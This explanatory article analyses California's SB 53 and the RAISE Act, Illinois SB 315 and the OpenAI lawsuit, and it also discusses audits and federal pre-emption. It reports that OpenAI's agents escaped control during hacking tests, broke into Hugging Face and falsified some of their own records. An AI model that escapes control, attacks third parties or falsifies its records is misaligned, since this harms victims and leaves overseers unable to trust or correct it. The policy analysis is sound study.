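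SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, the state doesn't have to show that a statement would have influenced a customer. But the ban on statements about risk covers only catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out an attack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

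Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and developers must not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what the company has done about their report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These protections could bring out the kind of evidence missing from the Codex dispute, such as a pre-release message in which staff discussed what the framework meant. But an engineer whose job doesn't involve these risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

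Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers can face them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act allows penalties of up to 3%. Nolan writes that penalties could run into millions, but this depends on how a court counts violations, which isn't defined in the law.

### Did anyone have to report the July break-in?

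A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The table compares the law's four kinds of incident with the break-in at Hugging Face. The right-hand column is an interpretation, not an official finding.

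| What the law counts | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No known theft of weights and no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the known damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe |
| Loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
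| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, because the agents falsified some of their own records |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was probably right about the first three kinds of incident, but the fourth is less clear. The law exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", though Mission Local describes it as exempting all evaluations. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exemption may not apply. Snow also spoke without the best evidence, because the outside investigators did not publish their findings about falsified records until later in August. The state could still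 have concluded that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Under the same definition, if a spy service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt. The group that got into Mythos in April would not have triggered a report either, because there is no sign that they accessed the weights or injured anyone.

SB 53 also addresses an argument Anthropic made in its June dispute with the White House, that Fable 5's answers posed little danger because other models could give the same ones. The law makes an exception for publicly available information, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook, so a competitor's chatbot doesn't count. The exception made no practical difference for Fable 5, because a jailbreak without serious harm isn't a reportable incident.

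The public can't tell whether any company has filed a report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The office can pass them to the legislature or the governor, but CalMatters (2025) points out that those copies may be redacted. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized annual summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

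### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, then sued on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53.

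One likely reason is that the older laws offer better remedies. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework or makes a false statement faces only a fine. In the new suit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the order would require monitoring and secure test environments.

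Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If each of those counted as one violation, the fines would total at least $200,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement to every customer, which would make the total much larger.

The suit may also get the state better evidence than its subpoenas did, because a judge can order a company to produce documents and penalise it for refusing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has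 identified. It also says it has been open about its incidents and will keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### What lawmakers took out

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. It would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. Members of Congress who opposed it had called the concerns behind it hypothetical.

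Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage the risks and the state checks what they say. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version of SB 53 would have required an annual outside audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

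Lawmakers removed the audit requirement from the California bill. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks of internal use. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which helps explain why a break-in without injuries fell outside the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

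Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's text gives him some support. It counted a model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, whether or not anyone was hurt. It is much less certain that the audits would have prevented the break-in, because an auditor would have had to notice a weakness in the test environment that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

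### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That October, while the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, predicted that she might ask for amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. She did, and under the final terms she announced that December, companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

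| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Models that took over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
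| Audit duty | Annual | None | None |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

The shorter deadline would matter most when a company is slow to disclose an incident, as OpenAI was with the Medicare break-in. But a deadline applies only to incidents that meet a law's definition, so the definitions matter more than the number of hours.

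Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to get an independent audit every year from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to require outside safety auditors. California had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement.

In September 2026 California took up the question of who is fit to audit AI, with two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, that began as bills in early 2025. SB 813 was originally meant to have the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 was meant to create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would give customers and officials somewhere to complain about a bad auditor, but it would not make auditors competent.

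### What an audit could find

The Codex dispute shows what an audit could add. An auditor could read internal messages from before the release to see whether OpenAI's staff already understood the framework to require autonomy as well as a high cyber rating. OpenAI's reading would look honest if they did, but would look like an excuse if the argument first appeared after the complaint. The auditor could also repeat the autonomy tests and check which safeguards were running on the day of the release.

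An auditor examining the July break-in could compare what OpenAI had promised to do about security warnings with how its staff handled the ones they received. If OpenAI's framework promised only an "appropriate" response, the auditor would have little to measure against. The main weakness of auditing a company against its own policy, as the early version of SB 53 proposed, is that a company with a strict policy can fail while one with a vague policy passes. The auditor could avoid this by also judging whether the safeguards are good enough, but experts don't agree on a standard for that.

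Annual audits are also slow compared with model releases. At the 2026 pace, a leading developer would release about seven models between audits, so customers may have moved on to a model's successors by the time an auditor reports on it. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's habits, such as whether it follows up on warnings and keeps complete records, than to deciding whether a particular model is safe.

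It isn't clear who could do the audits. Security assessment firms can compare records with a standard, but testing a frontier model takes different skills, which groups such as METR and Redwood have. Auditors paid by the companies they examine would also have the same reason to be lenient as auditors under the White House's voluntary accord.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The contributors' later jobs illustrate how small this field is. One writer has since joined the state emergency office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but a state that wants auditors with no ties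 to the companies or the government will have few to choose from.

The California attorney general's office needs its own experts to make use of an audit. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

### Older ideas and new demands

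Most of these provisions are older than the incidents they now seem to address. Lawmakers wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, and the idea of compulsory audits goes back at least to SB 1047. The summer's break-ins did not inspire the audit requirements, though they may have made them easier to defend. None of these laws was a response to the Fable 5 dispute.

OpenAI's proposal of August 2026 responded directly to the break-ins. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Developers would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". The word "and" matters here, as it does in the Codex complaint, because an agent that took over somebody's website without reading anything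 confidential might not count. The proposal as quoted also doesn't specify whom a company would have to tell.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, presents the request as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, so it must mean SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders opposed. SB 53 is more modest than SB 1047 and so easier to support, and OpenAI made its request when it badly needed to show that it had learned something. The proposal would still place a real duty on the company. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, while several business groups opposed it or wanted changes.

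In September, Wiener joined Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, in calling for AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with independent checks. They said such an agreement would not replace government action, but that the technology was probably moving faster than governments could. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local.

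Critics of SB 53 disagree about whether its modest requirements are a flaw. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicted that enforcement would depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The prediction was reasonably accurate for 2026, when a watchdog group raised the Codex complaint and the public learned of the break-ins from the companies, their victims and journalists.

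The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that disclosure and incident reports leave companies free to experiment and let lawmakers base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that changes so quickly, but it works only if the reports cover those risks, and the most prominent AI incident of the year did not have to be reported.

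### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), and the AI industry has often complained about having to follow different rules in different states. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and rejected it in July. That November, California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general opposed a new attempt to put pre-emption into a defence bill, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. The coalition included Republicans from states such as Utah and Tennessee, so the dispute was not only between Democratic states and President Trump.

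The administration also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month, Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting to a plan by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, to use its powers to override state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes this as part of a pattern. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court to rule that a state had overstepped its powers or that an existing federal law overrides the state's.

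Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local in September 2026 that he didn't regret doing so, because federal regulation would be better. A single national law would be simpler for companies and would protect people in states that have passed nothing. But if Congress set weak rules and barred states from setting stronger ones, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

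California can let companies meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, even if they then report only to the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Bonta's suit against OpenAI would be harder to pre-empt, because it relies on nuisance and unfair competition law, which apply to businesses of every kind. A federal law that overrode only state rules written for AI might not affect those laws.
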